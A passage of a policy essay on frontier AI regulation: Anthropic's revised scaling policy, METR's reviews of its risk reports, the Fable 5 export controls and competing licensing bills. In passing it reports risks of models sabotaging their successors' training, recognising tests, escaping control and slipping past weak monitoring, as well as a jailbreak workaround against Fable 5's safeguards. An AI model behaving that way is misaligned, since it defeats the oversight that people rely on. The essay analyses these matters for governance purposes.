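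Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build the required security in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it would amount to a pause. He thought a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors. The old rules also gave staff a reason to argue that a model was below a threshold, since admitting otherwise could halt the company. He expected more honest risk assessments once an unwelcome conclusion could no longer force a halt.

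Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Evan Hubinger had told a critic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" in the policy, and that anyone who thought otherwise could not have read it. Oliver Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others said people had chosen careers, or decided to support Anthropic, partly because of the policy.

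Hubinger replied that he had said where the lines were, but never that Anthropic wouldn't move them. He had always expected such policies to work by becoming law, and he now thought people should put less faith in them because that looked unlikely. Karnofsky said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of his, and that he had expected the first version to change beyond recognition. He wished it had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. He accepted that the complaints probably had some truth, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

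Anthropic's earlier commitment was already conditional in one sense. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had broadened the escape clause in the second version of its policy, so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. But Mowshowitz observed that the old clause applied when somebody else went first, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic itself be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it considers adequate.

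Several of the harshest critics thought the decision itself was right. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic should abandon it but still be accountable for having made the promise. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came to accept it, because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an open change to a commitment the company would not keep. They worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also thought that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pressing much harder for regulation.

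Anthropic has good reasons to think that a lone pause would have serious drawbacks and might achieve little. The same reasons were available in 2023, when the company made the commitment and its critics predicted that competition would weaken it.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company thinks every frontier developer should do from what it will do on its own. The table summarizes the main entries.

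| What the AI can do | Recommended for the whole industry | Anthropic's own plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Stand in for the few experts who could design new ones | The same argument, to a standard that holds against well-funded groups | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and advise policymakers |
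| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | A strong argument that it will not do so with catastrophic results | Describe its abilities, its behaviour and the monitoring in Risk Reports |
| Automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the AI itself | Pursue security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test alignment systematically |

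The middle column is close to affirmative safety, except that it sets no numerical limits. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. The company now supports this burden of proof for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It says it will try to follow them where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It expects to meet the recommended standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee it.

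To make up for the lost commitment, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers some models that only Anthropic's staff can use, and must explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models already pose similar risks, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

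Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself on but does not promise to meet. One goal was to build a system that could find ways around its classifiers as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so combined. Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it reached this goal in October, almost three months early. Williams and Freund welcomed both documents but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

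### METR's reviews

METR, the non-profit that helped design the first policy, has since reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. On misalignment, Anthropic argued that its models probably could not do much harm in secret, that they were very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways testers had missed, and that monitoring would probably prevent the kinds of misalignment it knew about from causing a catastrophe. It listed weaknesses in this argument, including the chance that models recognize tests more often than it believes.

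METR gave its verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the unredacted version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

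A regulator who required proof of safety would have rejected the report, while one who required evidence of danger would have had no grounds to intervene. The verdict rests mostly on what the model can't yet do, so it won't hold as models become more capable.

A second review dealt with automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold for this is met if the company sees or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, and a plausible cause is that AI is doing much of the research. If methods and computing power together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

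*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the judgment was close. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers can't easily judge for themselves.

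On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its IPO prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain.

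The old policy had a very similar threshold, which people at Anthropic generally understood to require security against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky thought the company could not meet this requirement, among others, in time without something like a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic must take the measures in the last row of the table, but it can continue training.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nonetheless delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 staff from building models to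 safety and security work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent at the next opening.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic lost somewhat less than six weeks of progress, because smaller-scale research continued. Amodei expected this research to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot reposted in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and made an important sacrifice to do so. Six weeks is probably too short to count, but the delay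 is some evidence against the view that no leading company would slow down alone.

The delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop if it had to. Anthropic chose how long the delay would last and will decide whether it has made enough progress to end the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That position leaves the burden of proof with people who think AI can't be built safely.

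### Scores from outside

Few outsiders have checked systematically whether companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about an earlier set of eight promises, made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the public has no evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since one that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret would also score badly.

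In 2025, SaferAI, the non-profit that Simeon Campos founded, graded 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

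## 2024 to 2026: who must show what under laws and bills

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, so legislators have tried to put some of the same duties into law. Their laws and bills differ on whether a developer may release a model when the evidence about it is inconclusive. Most of the American ones would allow the release.

### SB 1047: from assurance to care

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, was one of the bill's sponsors, which in California means it helped write the bill and campaigned for it. In 2023, the Center had published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI scientists and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

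The bill's first version put much of the burden on developers before training began. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties if it could reasonably rule out that its model would have hazardous capabilities, even after someone modified it. Otherwise, the developer needed a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against such dangers. In August, legislators replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care".

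If a developer spends six months testing whether a model helps novices make biological weapons and gets mixed results, it can't give reasonable assurance that the model is safe. But it may well have taken reasonable care, which depends on how it behaved and what other careful companies would have done. The final bill still banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, but the state's attorney general would have had to prove that risk in court, and could have sought fines only once harm had occurred or was imminent.

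In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047. It objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred and to a new state agency writing detailed standards while the science was so young. It preferred that companies write their own safety plans and face liability if a catastrophe showed that a plan was inadequate. Legislators dropped the agency and narrowed enforcement before harm. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

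At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests, but it did not make release depend on those results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Publishing a framework or judging the risk

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a weaker bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. No official has to agree that the model is safe. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer may release the model unless its own framework forbids this. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented a change like Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment.

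The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028.

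The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with chemical weapons or loss of control. One way to comply is to follow a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk and may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin to allow for the limits of their tests and safeguards. A signatory that can't tell whether the risk is acceptable should therefore not proceed.

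This is the closest that any law in force comes to affirmative safety, but the company still chooses the criteria and judges whether its model meets them. Signing the Code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can challenge a company's judgement, but companies don't need its approval before releasing a model.

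### June 2026: a voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directed federal agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities to determine which models counted as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a government review period before release that is voluntary for developers. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order explicitly creates no power to require licences or clearance. Formally, a developer could release a model whatever the review found.

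Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using two of the company's models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyber defenders. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, published by Fortune, that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards.

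The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. But administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities and that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said officials had first asked it to pull the model within 90 minutes without giving details.

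Anthropic then had to satisfy the government. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Federal testers examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

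So fairly little evidence was enough to stop the model, and the company had to supply the evidence for its return without a published standard to meet. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that applying the standard used to stop the model to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can prevent every jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Russell had accepted that consequence, but he wanted the criteria stated. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. If so, the United States has a form of licensing that no statute describes.

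### What Congress and the companies proposed

Amodei called for a government power to block models shortly before the government used such a power against his company. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that governments should block or reverse releases that "do not meet high standards of safety", as Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The details of Anthropic's proposal are more cautious than Russell's rule, although this statement sounds close to it.

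In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed mandatory tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, with outside evaluators to review the results. Under one of several enforcement options it offered legislators, an agency could act if the evaluation was missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. A developer therefore couldn't gain by not looking for danger. But if a proper evaluation left the risk uncertain, the agency would have no grounds to act. One suggested safeguard against overreach would stop the agency from relying on its own assessment of the risk.

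In July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House, after circulating a broader draft in June. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, which would judge whether safeguards were adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is much looser than the numerical limits in *Affirmative safety*, since large enough expected benefits could justify almost any risk. But an evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified fell short, which would give it a reason to be strict.

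The evaluator cannot veto a release, though. The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model only with a written finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says a preliminary finding could support a suspension of up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. A day after the bill's text was released, two other House members announced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

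OpenAI asked for mandatory rules in September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has changed his position more than once. He asked for licensing in 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The September request doesn't necessarily mean that he favours licensing again, because a law can require tests without making release depend on them. OpenAI had already published a blueprint for federal rules that included evaluations of severe risks and outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that these relied on methods that did not yet exist. If a law required models to pass a test that nobody has designed, it could block every model or have very little effect.

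Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a "duty of care", which would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. This resembles the final version of SB 1047. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that they also wanted a federal power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in court. If the company must challenge an order, the model normally stays off the market while the judge decides, whereas if the government must first persuade a judge, the model stays on sale in the meantime.

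The Center for AI Safety's political arm joined other organizations in a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published that month. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government rather than by the companies. They did not ask that developers prove safety before scaling.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act and with the agency-review option in Anthropic's June framework.

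| | Anthropic, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who evaluates the model | A qualified outsider, perhaps licensed | A licensed outsider, for the largest developers | A registered outsider that certifies itself |
| What the government needs to stop it | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or one that finds significant risk | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A federal court order, after proving imminent catastrophic risk |
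| After a proper but inconclusive evaluation | The developer may release | The developer may release, though the evaluator can prescribe corrections | The developer may release |

Safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk, so critics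 thought it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

Hashim says the draft has good provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. He attributes its weakness to Anthropic's experience with the government, and the Fable 5 episode makes the company's demand for a judge easier to understand. But a court could protect developers from arbitrary officials by checking whether they had met a published standard, without requiring proof that catastrophe is imminent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

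On 19 November, three House members published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and outside checks, and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would leave states free to set stronger rules. One sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said in a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (2026) that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use. That puts a duty on the developer, but a company could meet it and still not know whether its model is dangerous. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly criticizes such emergency powers for assuming that somebody can recognize an imminent catastrophe.

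The White House has continued to rely on voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they will choose their auditors before they know the standards. Because the agreement is voluntary, it gives an auditor with doubts no legal power to delay a model.

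### The case against licensing

Some analysts think even a well-designed licence would put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that critics should have to make the case for restrictions. Anyone can imagine a disaster, but an inventor can rarely prove that it won't happen. If any remaining doubt is enough to block an invention, society loses useful inventions, and few people notice the loss. Thierer made an exception for harms that are likely, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Supporters of licensing reply that waiting until a catastrophe looks likely may leave no time to prevent it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strong the warning must be to justify restrictions.

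Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that the cost of building a capable model keeps falling, so a licensing system would have to cover more and more developers or let dangerous models through. They also thought licensing would concentrate the market in a few companies. Most of the 2026 proposals exempt small companies, which answers the objection about concentration but makes the coverage problem worse. Anthropic's own tests after the Fable 5 order support the objection about coverage. The models that could reproduce the exploit included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which no American licence would have kept from users elsewhere. A licence could still delay the most capable models and give defenders time to prepare, but that helps only while the leading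 developers are well ahead.

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also object that they can't monitor what people do with a model or stop someone from removing its safeguards. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as no computer maker can guarantee that about a computer. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and feared that restricting development would concentrate power in a few companies and governments.

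The reply is that a mistake with open weights can't be undone, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours. That is a reason to ask for stronger evidence of safety before release, at least for models near a dangerous threshold. But the evidence would be no easier to produce, and a strict rule would probably end the open release of frontier models.

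Opponents also fear that officials would use licences to punish companies they dislike. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The order against Fable 5 followed within months. Although this sequence doesn't show that the order was retaliation, it does show why a company might want published criteria and a quick appeal, which a licensing law could provide and the export controls did not.

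### What the public wants

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults with a margin of error of 2.8 points. In it, 89 percent supported making AI companies have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 80 percent supported letting the federal government block a system "if it is found to pose a risk". Neither question covered what should happen if reviewers could not tell whether a system posed a risk.
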